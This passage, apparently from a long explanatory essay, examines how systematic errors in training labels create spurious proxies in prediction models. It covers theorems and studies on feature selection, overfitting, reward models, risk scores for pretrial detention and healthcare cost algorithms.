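(The paper writes the error as the truth minus the label, but its formulas hold with the sign used here.) The weights are wrong by *γβ* + *α*. In the worked example, *β* is 0.5 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. The label's error, 0.5*m* plus noise, depends on *x*₂ but not on *c*, so *γ* is 0, and *α* is 0 for *x*₁ and 0.25 for *x*₂. The resulting weights are 0.5 for *x*₁ and 0.25 for *x*₂, as before.

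The two parts of the mistake affect predictions differently. Suppose doctors understate every patient's deviation from average severity by 30 percent. Then *γ* is −0.3, *α* is zero, and all the weights shrink by 30 percent. Predictions will be too close to the average, but the ranking of patients stays the same. Spurious proxies come from *α*, which can give weight to features that should have none and so change the ranking.

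The second proposition is that if the label's error is correlated with the features, the finished model's prediction error (the truth minus the prediction) is correlated with them too. In the worked example, its correlation with *x*₂ is −0.45, so the model overestimates disease in people who often visit doctors and underestimates it in people who rarely do. More data from the same source would only make the estimates of the wrong weights more precise.

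The third proposition shows that the model's squared error on the true outcome is at least the error of a regression trained on the true outcome, plus the variance of the part of the prediction that comes from the mistaken weights. With the exact weights from the worked example, the error equals this minimum, 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625.

Unlike shared error, random error in the label does not change the weights. The label in the example has noise with a variance of 0.25. If the variance were 25, the weights would be the same, but estimating them would require many more patients. Mikhaeil and colleagues note that shared error resembles omitted-variable bias, in which a regression attributes the effect of a variable missing from the data to another variable. Here the missing variable affects the label but not the outcome that people care about.

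Their propositions cover linear regression, but the point also holds for models that can fit any pattern. With enough data, such a model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average label among people with the same combination of features. That average is the average true value plus the average error, so the model reproduces every part of the error that the features can predict.

In the questionnaire example, such a model would predict a 76 percent risk for people who report both exposures, because 76 percent of them report the disease. A linear regression without an interaction term cannot represent an error that occurs only with one combination of answers. For these people, the flexible model therefore fits reported disease better than the regression does, but fits true disease worse.

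### Pseudo-states

Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026) approach shared errors from the opposite direction in their preprint *From Garbage to Gold*, which tries to explain why models trained on thousands of error-ridden columns often predict so well. The work grew out of a project at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi that predicted first strokes and heart attacks from uncleaned hospital data on 588,105 patients. Two of the three researchers have applied for a patent on methods that implement parts of the theory.

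Lee-St. John and colleagues assume that a few hidden states, such as chronic inflammation or a weak heart, cause both the outcome and a large number of predictors, which staff record with errors. They also assume that, given the hidden states, the true values of the predictors are independent of each other, and so are the errors. They prove that the chance of misidentifying a patient's hidden states then falls exponentially as the number of predictors grows, provided that the predictors together can distinguish every combination of states. This generalizes what happens with many features like *x*₁.

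One way to relax the assumption about errors is to let a hidden switch change the error rates of many predictors at once, while the individual errors remain independent for a given position of the switch. For example, one clinic's staff might skip half the entries on every form, at random. If the switch affects only a fixed number of predictors, the others eventually outweigh them and the uncertainty about the hidden states disappears. If the number of affected predictors grows along with the data, the remaining uncertainty equals the uncertainty about which position of the switch applies to the patient.

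When the data don't show which patients are affected by the faulty process, the limit on performance is worst if half of them are, at one bit of information per patient. If 99 percent are affected, it is only 0.08 bits, because a model can nearly always assume the process was faulty and adjust for it. But this calculation applies only to errors in the predictors. A clinic that omitted half of its stroke diagnoses would also produce faulty labels, and knowing the predictors' hidden states would not correct them.

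In the other case, which is closer to care-seeking, the errors share a common cause. Lee-St. John and colleagues agree that averaging such errors converges to the shared bias. They have no full mathematical model of this case, but they offer what they call the absorption hypothesis. Adding the source of the error to the list of hidden states makes the remaining errors independent again. A sufficiently flexible model might learn this longer list by itself and represent the source of the error internally as a "pseudo-state". The weighted sum of a hundred visit scores is a simple pseudo-state that linear regression can learn.

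A pseudo-state is useful when the label is free of the shared error. Suppose a severity score from last year's records replaces the screening reading. The score equals *c* + *m* plus noise with variance 1, and the label equals *c* plus noise. With this score alone, the model predicts the construct with a squared error of 0.67. If the model also has the visits feature, *x*₂, least squares gives the score a weight of 0.4 and *x*₂ a weight of −0.2. Although *x*₂ is uncorrelated with the label, subtracting it removes some of the care-seeking from the score, and the error falls to 0.60. With many features like *x*₂, the error approaches 0.50, the same as with the screening reading, which contained no shared error.

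If the label again contains 0.5*m*, the weights become 0.5 for the severity score and exactly 0 for *x*₂. A negative weight on *x*₂ would help subtract care-seeking from the score, but a positive weight would help predict the care-seeking in the label, and the two effects cancel. The squared error on the construct is 0.75, and adding more features like *x*₂ makes no difference. The model's predictions still rise by 0.5 for every unit of *m*, entirely through the severity score, although someone who inspected the weights might conclude that the model ignores care-seeking.

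If the label contained *m* in full, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.2 and the error would be 1.20, which is worse than the 1.00 from giving every patient the average score. With many features like *x*₂, the error would approach 1.50.

Lee-St. John and colleagues call this danger "malignant overfitting". Their example is a hospital whose coding practice affects both the patient histories used as predictors and the diagnosis used as the label. The model can isolate the coding practice as a pseudo-state, but the pattern in the predictors looks the same whether a disease or a coding habit produced it. If the pseudo-state also predicts the label, the model will use it. Lee-St. John and colleagues conclude that no number of additional predictors can filter out this kind of error, and that someone must either clean the label or use outside information to find and remove the pseudo-state.

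### What the preprint proves

The formal proof behind the absorption hypothesis deals with a different problem, in which one predictor directly causes another. Suppose a diagnosis of diabetes prompts an eye examination. The two entries will then occur together more often than the patient's hidden states can explain. The proof adds a pseudo-state that has the same probability as the diagnosis for each combination of hidden states. It makes the diagnosis a copy of the pseudo-state, and the examination now depends on the pseudo-state as it previously did on the diagnosis. Every combination of entries then has the same probability as before, but no predictor causes another.

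The proof is sound, but it shows only that the two descriptions fit the data equally well, not that a model in training will arrive at the second. For shared measurement error, Lee-St. John and colleagues rely on an analogy with this proof and on a rearrangement of the predictors' covariances. The rearrangement is correct almost by definition, because the errors are assumed to have a common source and to be independent once that source is held fixed. The actual hypothesis is that a flexible model can find the source from a realistic amount of data, and they say the conditions for success remain largely unknown.

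Another argument for the hypothesis comes from psychometrics, where researchers have long added method factors to their statistical models. This is weaker support than it may seem, because a psychologist who fits a method factor usually specifies in advance which answers came from which questionnaire or rater, whereas the hypothesis is about a model that has to infer this from the correlations.

The harmful effect does not depend on the hypothesis. For linear regression, it follows from the propositions of Mikhaeil and colleagues. It also occurs in a flexible model with enough data, because the best prediction of a faulty label includes the predictable part of the label's error. By the same reasoning, a flexible model trained on accurate labels will make the best possible use of faulty predictors once it has enough data, whether or not it contains anything like a pseudo-state. The hypothesis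 would explain how a model does this with limited data.

The preprint's simulations do not test either effect of a shared error, because they included no common source of error and no error in the label. Each of the 20 runs generated 4,000 predictors, half of them pure noise, from four hidden states. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned from 12,000 simulated cases and predicted another 3,000. Each predictor was recorded correctly between 87.5 and 92.5 percent of the time, with independent errors. Large sets of these faulty predictors eventually gave better predictions than a small set of perfectly measured ones, even when the program picked the large sets at random. This supports the claim about independent errors.

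Without an independent check on its outcomes, the Abu Dhabi project cannot show whether its model learned a shared error. Lee-St. John and colleagues credit part of the model's success to local quirks in the data, including the hospital's coding habits, which a model built for many hospitals would have had to discard. If the same habits affected which strokes and heart attacks the hospital recorded, some of that success could have come from predicting what the hospital coded rather than which patients had these events.

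## How does this differ from overfitting?

A model overfits when it fits accidents of the particular sample it learned from. Suppose three of the stroke patients in a training set happen to share a birthday. A flexible model may treat that date as a risk factor, which improves its predictions on the training data, but the next sample will not contain the same coincidence. An overfitted model therefore does better on its training data than on held-out data, the records kept out of training. A shared measurement error, by contrast, recurs in every sample that the same people or instruments label in the same way, including the held-out data, so a model that predicts the error scores better there too.

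A model can both overfit and learn shared measurement error. In the linear example with one screening reading and ten scores for minor visits, a regression trained on 50 patients has an expected squared error of 0.60 on its training labels and 1.00 on held-out labels. With 5,000 patients, the two errors are 0.771 and 0.774, so almost no overfitting remains. The error on the construct also falls, from 0.95 to 0.73, but a regression on the screening reading alone would reach 0.52 with only 50 patients. These figures assume normal distributions and no constant term.

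The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of irreducible variation in the outcome, variance due to the particular sample the model learned from, and squared bias, where bias is the difference between the average prediction across samples and the true average. Overfitting is excess variance, and more data reduces it. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show that errors in the label add bias, which more data does not reduce. For a yes-or-no label, the model's learned probability for people with given features equals the true probability, plus the share of them with a false positive label, minus the share with a false negative one. In the earlier stroke illustration, false negatives took 0.2 points off the true rate for patients who readily see a doctor and 1.0 point off it for those who stay away.

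| Check or remedy | Overfitting | Shared measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between training and held-out error | Large | No gap of its own |
| More data from the same source | Reduces the problem | Leaves it in place, and gives a more precise estimate of the error's pattern |
| Regularisation, which penalises large weights or complex models | Usually helps | Unreliable, and can weaken real predictors more than spurious ones |
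| Cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, in rotation | Reveals the problem and favours a simpler model | Favours the model that predicts the error |
| Comparing models on a reference label | The simpler model wins, as it does on ordinary held-out labels | The model without the spurious proxy wins, although it loses on ordinary held-out labels |

The last row compares models because a single model's error can be misleading. In the linear example with one visits score, using the score made the model's predictions of the construct worse. Even so, the model had a lower error on the construct than on the label, which also contained noise.

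Regularisation can even favour the spurious features. Ridge regression, a common form, penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the example with ten visit scores, a penalty that halves the weight on the screening reading reduces the weights on the visit scores by only 15 percent, because ten small weights add little to that sum. The weights on ten screening readings would shrink just as little, so the result depends on which kind of feature the database has more of.

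### Random errors and patterned errors

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks could perfectly fit randomly assigned labels on their training images. Because the labels had no relationship to the images, the networks had to memorise the training images, and they did no better than chance on new ones.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, examined which parts of a network label errors affect. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, replaced some training labels with random ones, and kept the test labels clean. To compare two networks, they checked whether images that were close neighbours in one network's internal representation were also close in the other's. In large networks, the hidden layers were about as informative after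 training with moderate noise as after training on clean labels. Most of the damage was in the last layer, which turns the internal representation into a choice of class.

Random label errors do limited harm partly because the right label can remain the most common one. If researchers replace 20 percent of the digit labels at random, about 82 percent of the sevens still have the right label, because some replacements are correct by chance, and each wrong digit accounts for only 2 percent. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will still be right. But if the annotators read every narrow seven as a one, the most common label for narrow sevens is wrong, even if they make up only 1 percent of the images. The network can learn this error as a rule and apply it to new images, and its answers will count as correct because they match test labels from the same annotators.

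Umar and colleagues tested only random errors, so their experiments do not directly show how networks treat patterned ones. They found that networks trained separately on the same noisy labels differed in their final outputs, and that the difference reflected the amount of noise. They suggest using this disagreement to estimate noise when no clean labels are available. This method would probably miss a patterned error, since separately trained networks could all learn the same pattern and agree.

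### More labels, wider gaps

In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) tested what happens as a model receives more labels that contain a systematic error. They used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people label next. Of their five methods, one chose examples at random and one chose those the model was least certain about. The other three also tried to reduce differences in performance between two groups.

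One experiment used 1994 US census records labeled by whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, but only a tenth of the women. Li and colleagues treated income as a proxy for something else, such as a person's contribution to the economy. They simulated that underlying quantity by switching the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until both sexes had the same rate of positive labels. The models learned from the recorded labels, starting with 10 and increasing to a maximum of 200.

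One of the fairness methods appeared to work when accuracy was measured against recorded income. The model was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap shrank as more labels were added. But the model was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated construct, and that gap grew. Methods of this kind can also direct data collection to the wrong group. An algorithm that collects more labels from whichever group has the lower measured accuracy would have collected them from men.

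The other experiment used 1,471 tweets, each judged for offensive language by about ten crowd workers. For every tweet, Li and colleagues recorded the label from the worker whose judgements showed the largest disparity against African American English. Their reference labels were majority votes by other workers, who were told to consider context instead of reacting to particular words. As the model received more labels, the accuracy gap between tweets in African American English and other tweets narrowed when measured on the recorded labels but widened on the reference labels. In both experiments, the method that looked fairest on the recorded labels was the least fair on the better labels.

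These results concern differences between groups, which can widen even while predictions improve for everyone. In the linear example, more data reduced the error on the construct, but a better choice of features would have reduced it much further. The sizes of the effects are also a poor guide to ordinary datasets, because Li and colleagues simulated the construct in one experiment and deliberately chose the worst available annotators in the other. The direction of the effects is more informative, because a model with ten labels has too little information to reproduce a pattern in the errors, while one with a few hundred can begin to do so.

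### Benign and "malignant" overfitting

A model can fit wrong labels exactly and still predict well. Peter Bartlett and colleagues named this *benign overfitting* in 2020, when they studied linear regression with many more features than examples. It requires a few strong patterns in the features, which carry the real relationship, and a very large number of weak ones. Many sets of weights then fit the training labels perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. This set fits the real relationship mainly through the strong patterns, and it fits the random error in each label through a combination of weak patterns that is nearly unique to that record. For example, if 100 training records each contain 10,000 irrelevant measurements, all independent and equally variable, fitting the random errors through these measurements adds only about 1 percent of the errors'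 variance to the prediction for a new record, because the new record has a different combination. Overfitting is not always this harmless, and in experiments by Umar and colleagues, noisy labels still affected the final layers of very large networks.

Lee-St. John and colleagues link benign overfitting to their theory of hidden states by dividing label errors into two kinds. Random errors are uncorrelated with the strong patterns in the predictors, so a model with enough predictors may be able to spread them among the weak ones. If benign overfitting does occur in the data at hand, they see little benefit in cleaning such errors. They warn that systematic errors that correlate with the predictors lead to "malignant overfitting". These errors lie among the strong patterns, together with the real causes of the outcome, so the model cannot disperse them without losing real signal too.

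The term "malignant overfitting" conveys the harm, but most of these cases are not overfitting in the usual sense. An overfitted model fails on new data from the same source, whereas these models succeed on it. The term is also misleading because the usual remedies for overfitting, such as more data or a simpler model chosen by cross-validation, would leave the error in place or select for it. The problem is closer to what psychologists call a lack of validity, because the model accurately predicts something other than what it was meant to predict.

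"Overfitting" is a better description if we treat hospitals, rather than patients, as the units of the sample. A model that relies on one hospital's unusual coding habit has learned an accident of which hospital was sampled. It will do worse at the next hospital, and training on data from fifty hospitals would reduce the habit's influence. But if patients who avoid doctors go undiagnosed everywhere, the data from all fifty hospitals will contain the same error, and testing on ordinary labels from a fifty-first will not reveal it.

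### Leakage, confounding and shortcuts

*Data leakage* occurs when the training data contain information about the answer that the model will not have in use. For example, a model for diagnosing pneumonia that receives a list of the antibiotics prescribed after diagnosis will do very well in testing and badly in practice, even if every diagnosis in the data is correct. A spurious proxy such as last year's colonoscopy, by contrast, remains available in use, and the model continues to predict recorded diagnoses well. The two problems can overlap when a database defines diabetes by a blood-sugar reading that the model also receives. Any error in that reading affects both the label and the predictor, and including the reading is also leakage if it will not be available at the time of prediction.

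*Confounding* occurs when a common cause of two variables creates an association that someone could mistake for an effect of one on the other. Care-seeking would confound a study that used hospital records to test whether colonoscopies cause strokes. But confounding does not require measurement error. Smoking both stains fingers and causes lung cancer, so a model can legitimately use stained fingers to predict cancer. Gruber and colleagues show that a model typically predicts more precisely with a relevant variable than without it. For example, adding smoking to the cancer model would improve its predictions of cancer. Adding a perfect measure of care-seeking to the stroke model would also improve its predictions of recorded strokes, but could worsen its predictions of actual strokes.

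*Shortcut learning* usually means relying on an easy cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail on photographs of cows on a beach. The training labels are correct, so the original annotators could expose the fault by labelling some beach photographs. If the annotators shared an error with the predictors, they would probably repeat it on the new photographs, and their labels would not expose it. A cue can be both a shortcut and a spurious proxy. Suppose radiologists are more likely to diagnose pneumonia from an unclear X-ray when the patient is in intensive care, and those X-rays show signs of a portable scanner. A network that uses these signs relies on a shortcut, and part of its measured accuracy comes from predicting the radiologists' habit.

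### Systematic errors that do little harm

Some systematic errors do not create spurious proxies. If a scale reads two kilograms too high for everyone, a model trained on its readings will predict weights that are two kilograms too high. No feature gains or loses influence, and subtracting two kilograms corrects the predictions.

For yes-or-no labels, the formula from Gruber and colleagues implies that label errors leave the predicted probabilities correct exactly when false positives and false negatives are equally common among people with each combination of features. They consider this very unlikely in practice. Reversing labels at the same rate in both directions meets this condition only if cases and non-cases are equally numerous. If clerks reverse 5 percent of labels at random, a true rate of 10 percent becomes 14 percent in the records, and a true rate of 30 percent becomes 32 percent.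 The predicted risks are wrong, but patients at higher risk still rank above those at lower risk. A hospital that needs only the ranking loses little if it has enough data.

In an experiment with reward models, a larger systematic error seems at first to do no harm. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers so that developers can train the chatbot to give answers that people prefer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one on pairs of answers that annotators had compared on a seven-point scale, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They then altered some of the training labels, either moving them one level up or down or replacing them with random levels. The table shows the average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher.

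| Share of labels altered | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25 percent | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50 percent | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75 percent | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100 percent | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Moving every label by one level made almost no difference, while replacing every label at random reduced accuracy almost to chance (0.5). Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level moves "systematic shift noise" and say the model compensates by adjusting the thresholds it learns between levels. But each label had an equal chance of moving up or down, so the errors largely cancelled out. A one-level move also cannot turn a preference for one answer into a preference for the other. The experiment is good evidence that the model tolerates small random errors, but it did not test errors that consistently go in one direction.

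The thresholds could probably correct for some errors of that kind. If annotators exaggerated every preference by one level, the model could move its thresholds closer to zero. This would not work for annotators who always favoured the first answer, because the thresholds in this experiment were symmetric around zero. No thresholds could remove a bias towards long answers, because the model has access to each answer's length and can reward it directly.

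### Accurate detectors and third variables

Researchers often treat high held-out accuracy as enough reason to use a model as a measuring instrument. Whitehill and Ramakrishnan (2018), in *Automatic Classifiers as Scientific Instruments*, examined what can go wrong. In their example, a scientist studying whether stress is related to academic performance replaces a stress questionnaire with a detector that analyses faces. The detector's output correlates with the questionnaire at *q*, and the questionnaire correlates with performance at *r*. If the detector's errors are equally likely to point in any direction, the expected correlation between its output and performance is *qr*, which is weaker than *r* but has the same sign.

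In a small study, chance can reverse the sign of a correlation. Whitehill and Ramakrishnan calculated this risk for two published studies, assuming the studies' correlations were the true ones. The risk was about 20 percent for a study of 14 people that used a wrist sensor (*q* = 0.57, *r* = −0.50) and about 30 percent for a study of 20 students that used an engagement detector (*q* = 0.50, *r* = 0.37). Significance testing does not remove the risk, because a correlation can be highly significant and still have the wrong sign.

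They also trained 250 versions of an engagement detector on the same photographs, using two network designs. Among versions with similar accuracy, the outputs of the two designs formed separate clusters, which suggests that the designs made different kinds of error. The correlation between two such versions could be as low as 0.64. A study's conclusion about a third variable could therefore depend on which detector it uses, even when the detectors agree with the labels equally well.

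Under their assumption of random directions, the risk of a wrong sign falls as the number of participants grows. But Whitehill and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that real detectors have biases, for example from lighting or the position of the head. Let *s* be the correlation between performance and the detector's error, meaning the part of its output that is uncorrelated with the questionnaire. The observed correlation in a large sample is then

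*qr* + √(1 − *q*²) × *s*

Suppose *q* is 0.8 and the true correlation between stress and exam marks is −0.15. If the detector mistakes a concentrating student's frown for stress, its errors might have a correlation of 0.3 with marks. The observed correlation is then −0.12 + 0.18 = 0.06, which has the wrong sign no matter how many students take part. Similarly, *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) points out that comparisons between groups are valid only if the classifier performs equally well in each group, and that this often fails when the study aims to show that conditions differ.

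These calculations assume that the questionnaire measures stress without error. If some people tend to give gloomy answers and their faces reveal this tendency, a detector that learns to recognise it will agree better with the questionnaire without measuring stress any better. Its value of *q* will rise, and researchers who use the detector will attribute to stress whatever is related to giving gloomy answers.

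## When does an extra feature make predictions of the truth worse?

Common advice in machine learning is to give a model every available feature, because the model will learn to use the informative ones and give the rest weights near zero. On this view, nobody needs to know why a feature predicts the outcome. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024), the law professor Julian Nyarko sums up the reasoning as "It can't hurt, right?" Researchers who follow it would use sunspots, shoe size or the price of coffee to predict reoffending if these predicted it well.

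In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show when this advice fails. With enough data, an extra feature generally improves predictions of the proxy label, but it can make predictions of the construct worse. This happened in the earlier linear example with a score of minor medical visits that was unrelated to disease. The paper's theorem covers any set of features, including ones related to the construct.

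### The theorem

Let *Y* be the construct, *Y*′ the proxy label, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the extra feature or group of features. The smaller model's prediction, *P*₁, is the average label among people with the same *X*. The larger model's prediction, *P*₂, is the average label among people with the same *X* and *Z*. A flexible model would approach these predictions with unlimited data, so the theorem leaves overfitting aside. In the formula, E is an average over the population, and a vertical bar means "among people with the same". Theorem 1 states that

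E[(*P*₂ − *Y*)²] − E[(*P*₁ − *Y*)²] = (E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*)]) − 2 E[Cov(*P*₂, *Y* | *X*)]

The left side is the increase in squared error on the construct from adding *Z* to the model. The large bracket on the right is the reduction in squared error on the label. It is never negative and equals the variance of the changes that *Z* makes to the model's predictions for each person. If those changes are unrelated to the construct, their whole variance is added to the squared error on the construct.

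The last term reduces the error when its covariance is positive, which means that among people with the same *X*, those with higher predictions also tend to have higher true values. If the covariance is zero or negative, the larger model cannot predict the construct better than the smaller one, and it does worse if *Z* changes the predictions at all.

In the linear example with one visits score, the bracketed term is 0.125 and the covariance is zero. The formula therefore gives an increase of 0.125, which matches the rise in squared error from 0.500 to 0.625.

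The identity also implies that adding *Z* helps exactly when the covariance is more than half the variance of the changes in the predictions. For each point that *Z* adds to a prediction, the true value must be more than half a point higher on average. A feature can therefore move predictions in the right direction on average and still make them less accurate, because the model relies on it too heavily.

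Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for a single feature whose contribution to the prediction is a constant times its value. Leaving the feature out gives better predictions of the construct if, with the other features held fixed, its correlation with the construct is zero or has the opposite sign from its correlation with the label. Researchers can calculate the correlation with the label from their data, but they usually can't observe the correlation with the construct, so they have to make assumptions about how the label came about.

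Squared error is meaningful only if the label and the construct have the same scale. A hospital that predicts costs in dollars to identify sick patients can compare only rankings. The half-point threshold then doesn't apply, but the rule about signs still does, because a feature that moves predictions in the wrong direction also lowers their correlation with the construct, provided that the smaller model's predictions were positively correlated with it.

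The common advice is correct for random error. In a preprint of the same paper, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that extra features never increase the squared error on the construct if the label equals the construct plus noise that is independent of all the features. The expected noise is then the same for everyone, so *Z* changes predictions of the label as it would change predictions of the construct. The true value rises by a full point for each point *Z* adds to the prediction, and the error on the construct falls by as much as the error on the label.

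### Why a heavily policed address can mislead

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the tools that help American judges decide whom to detain before trial. Developers train these tools on later arrests or convictions, although judges want to know the risk of later offences. Arrests depend on policing as well as offending. In a study they cite, Cai and colleagues measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for speeding.

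Past arrests are a *collider*, a variable with two causes, here offending and policing. Among people with the same number of past arrests, those who live under heavier policing tend to have committed fewer offences, even if offending is equally common everywhere.

For example, suppose two people have two past arrests each. Police make an arrest for one offence in five where the first person lives and one in ten where the second lives, so the first has probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. If each person's future offending is halfway between their own past number and a general average of 10, the first will commit 10 more offences and the second 15. At the same arrest rates, the first can expect 2 more arrests and the second 1.5. A model that has their addresses will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, who offends less often. If people's offending never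 changed, both could expect two more arrests, and adding the address to the arrest record would not improve the prediction.

The formal version uses linear equations in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Offending and neighbourhood policing each affect arrests with a weight of 0.4, and the parts of past and future offending that do not depend on neighbourhood have a covariance of 0.4. The remaining quantity, *β*, is the effect of neighbourhood on offending. Both models predict future arrests from past arrests, and the larger one also uses the level of policing. The squared errors below follow from the equations in the preprint by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues.

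| *β* | Error on arrests, without neighbourhood | Error on arrests, with neighbourhood | Error on offending, without neighbourhood | Error on offending, with neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.835 | 0.978 | 1.140 |
| 0.2 | 0.913 | 0.764 | 0.936 | 1.017 |
| 0.4 | 0.857 | 0.680 | 0.853 | 0.842 |
| 0.6 | 0.776 | 0.583 | 0.709 | 0.614 |

Neighbourhood always improves the predictions of arrests. But when it has no effect on offending, including it makes the predictions of offending worse than predicting the average for everyone, which would have an error of 1. The larger model gives policing a weight of 0.37. A model trained on offending itself would give it −0.08, because policing partly explains a long arrest record.

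In this example, the rule about signs excludes neighbourhood only when *β* is below about 0.09, but including it increases the squared error on offending until *β* reaches about 0.38. Between these values, neighbourhood does indicate a higher risk of offending, but the model overestimates how much higher. Including neighbourhood improves the correlation between prediction and offending once *β* is above about 0.28.

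Leaving out neighbourhood reduces the effect of policing on predictions but does not remove it, because past arrests also reflect policing. When *β* is 0, people in heavily policed areas offend no more than others, yet the smaller model's predictions still rise by 0.09 for each standard deviation of policing, compared with 0.40 for the larger model.

### Simulated offences and synthetic patients

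Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used real criminal records covering 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained both models to predict whether police arrested the person again. The smaller model used age and the number of past arrests, and the larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

The records do not show who actually offended again, so they simulated it. They set the log-odds of a new offence at

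−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + *ρ*

where *ρ* applies only to arrests in the heavily policed districts. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the probability is 43 percent if *ρ* is 0, 31 percent if it is −0.5 and 55 percent if it is 0.5. They judged the models by how often a randomly chosen offender got a higher score than a randomly chosen non-offender. The smaller model did better when *ρ* was negative, and the larger one did better when *ρ* was sufficiently positive.

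This exercise shows what follows from each assumption about offending, but not which assumption is true. The arrest records can't show that either, because they contain no independent measure of offending. *ρ* compares people of the same age with the same number of past arrests. It doesn't measure the effect of living in a district, and it can be negative even if the district has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

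The second case study used data released after a 2019 audit of a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The records are synthetic to protect patients' privacy, but they approximate the statistical relationships in the originals. Both models predicted medical costs in the following year. The larger one used 150 predictors, covering demographics, current health and past costs, while the smaller one used only the 128 about current health.

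Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then counted how many of the patients with the highest scores had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model identified more of these high-need patients at every programme size they examined, up to about 20,000 places. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to have lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care.

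This is better evidence than the arrest study, because the measure of need comes from the dataset and differs from the label. Repeating the comparison on the original records would make it more convincing. The comparison also removed past costs and demographics together, so it does not show which of them made the predictions worse. The measure of need counts only diagnosed chronic diseases, so patients who rarely see a doctor may look healthy in both that measure and the smaller model's features. Part of that model's advantage could therefore come from predicting who gets diagnosed.

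Based on these examples, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution about features with no obvious direct bearing on the risk. Removing such features one at a time may not reveal the problem. In the linear example with a hundred screening readings and a hundred visit scores, removing one visit score lowers the squared error on the construct by only about 0.00002, but removing all hundred eliminates most of that error. Related features are best tested together, which the theorem allows because *Z* can be a group of features.

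### The case for many redundant predictors

Lee-St. John and colleagues, whose preprint explains why models can predict well from thousands of error-ridden columns, give seemingly contrary advice. They warn against discarding a predictor just because it correlates weakly with the outcome, if it correlates strongly with other good predictors. In their theory, even perfect measurements of a few predictors would leave some uncertainty about a patient's hidden states, which only more predictors could remove.

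They therefore object to selection methods that penalise redundancy. A common method, minimum redundancy maximum relevance, selects features that predict the outcome well but have little correlation with each other. Once the best of these are chosen, it can rank pure noise above a useful feature that resembles one already chosen, because noise incurs no penalty. The Abu Dhabi project reduced more than 32,000 predictors to between about 900 and 4,000, using an automated method that did not penalise correlated predictors.

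Lee-St. John and colleagues disagree with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues less than it seems. Both groups expect more features to help when the label is accurate or has only random errors, and Lee-St. John and colleagues make an exception for some faulty labels. The exception concerns a method they call targeted residual expansion. It trains a model on the features chosen so far and subtracts the model's predictions from the labels. The differences, called residuals, are what the model has not yet explained. The method then adds the feature that best predicts the residuals and repeats the process.

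Large residuals identify patients whose condition the model predicts badly, provided the labels are accurate. If the labels contain errors, the residuals do too, and the method selects features that predict those errors. Lee-St. John and colleagues therefore reserve it for accurate labels. If the labels may be wrong, they recommend choosing features without using the label, based on how the features relate to one another. An algorithm finds clusters of correlated features, takes representatives from each cluster, and then adds similar features to the clusters that are measured least well.

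In the simulations, selection by residuals improved predictions faster at first, but selection by clusters had almost caught up by the time each method had chosen 1,500 of the 4,000 features. This suggests that ignoring the label during selection need not make predictions much worse. The simulations did not test whether ignoring it protects against faulty labels, because all the simulated outcomes were accurate.

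### Would that advice help with a shared error?

The linear example provides a simple test. Suppose an algorithm must choose 30 features from a database with many screening readings and visit scores, and an ordinary regression then learns to predict the faulty label from those features.

The first feature selected by residuals is a screening reading. Each added reading leaves less of the severity unexplained, and a visit score soon becomes the best predictor of the remaining residual. The final set has 20 readings and 10 visit scores. If the residuals came from an accurate label, it would have no visit scores.

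Selection by clusters finds two groups, the readings and the visit scores. Any two features in the same group have a correlation of 0.5, and features in different groups are uncorrelated. These correlations don't show which group reflects disease and which reflects a habit, so an algorithm that treats the groups equally would take 15 features from each.

| Basis for choosing 30 features | Screening readings | Visit scores | Squared error on the label | Squared error on the construct |
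|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals of the faulty label | 20 | 10 | 0.320 | 0.275 |
| Correlations among the features | 15 | 15 | 0.328 | 0.297 |
| Residuals of an accurate label | 30 | 0 | 0.532 | 0.032 |

The recommended method therefore does slightly worse than the one it is meant to replace. It keeps the label's errors from affecting which features the algorithm selects, but the regression still learns its weights from the faulty label and gives the visit scores positive weights.

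The method can do more harm when some features contain both disease and care-seeking. For example, severity scores from medical records might each be the sum of severity, care-seeking and independent noise, all with the same variance. Two such scores would have a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for two screening readings. The scores are more closely related because they share an error, so an algorithm that favours closely related features would choose them over the readings. Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in peer ratings, which agreed more closely with each other than with objective measures.

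Lee-St. John and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which an algorithm first finds the clusters and then keeps those that predict the outcome. In the linear example, the average of a hundred visit scores correlates at 0.41 with the faulty label, so the cluster would pass this check too.

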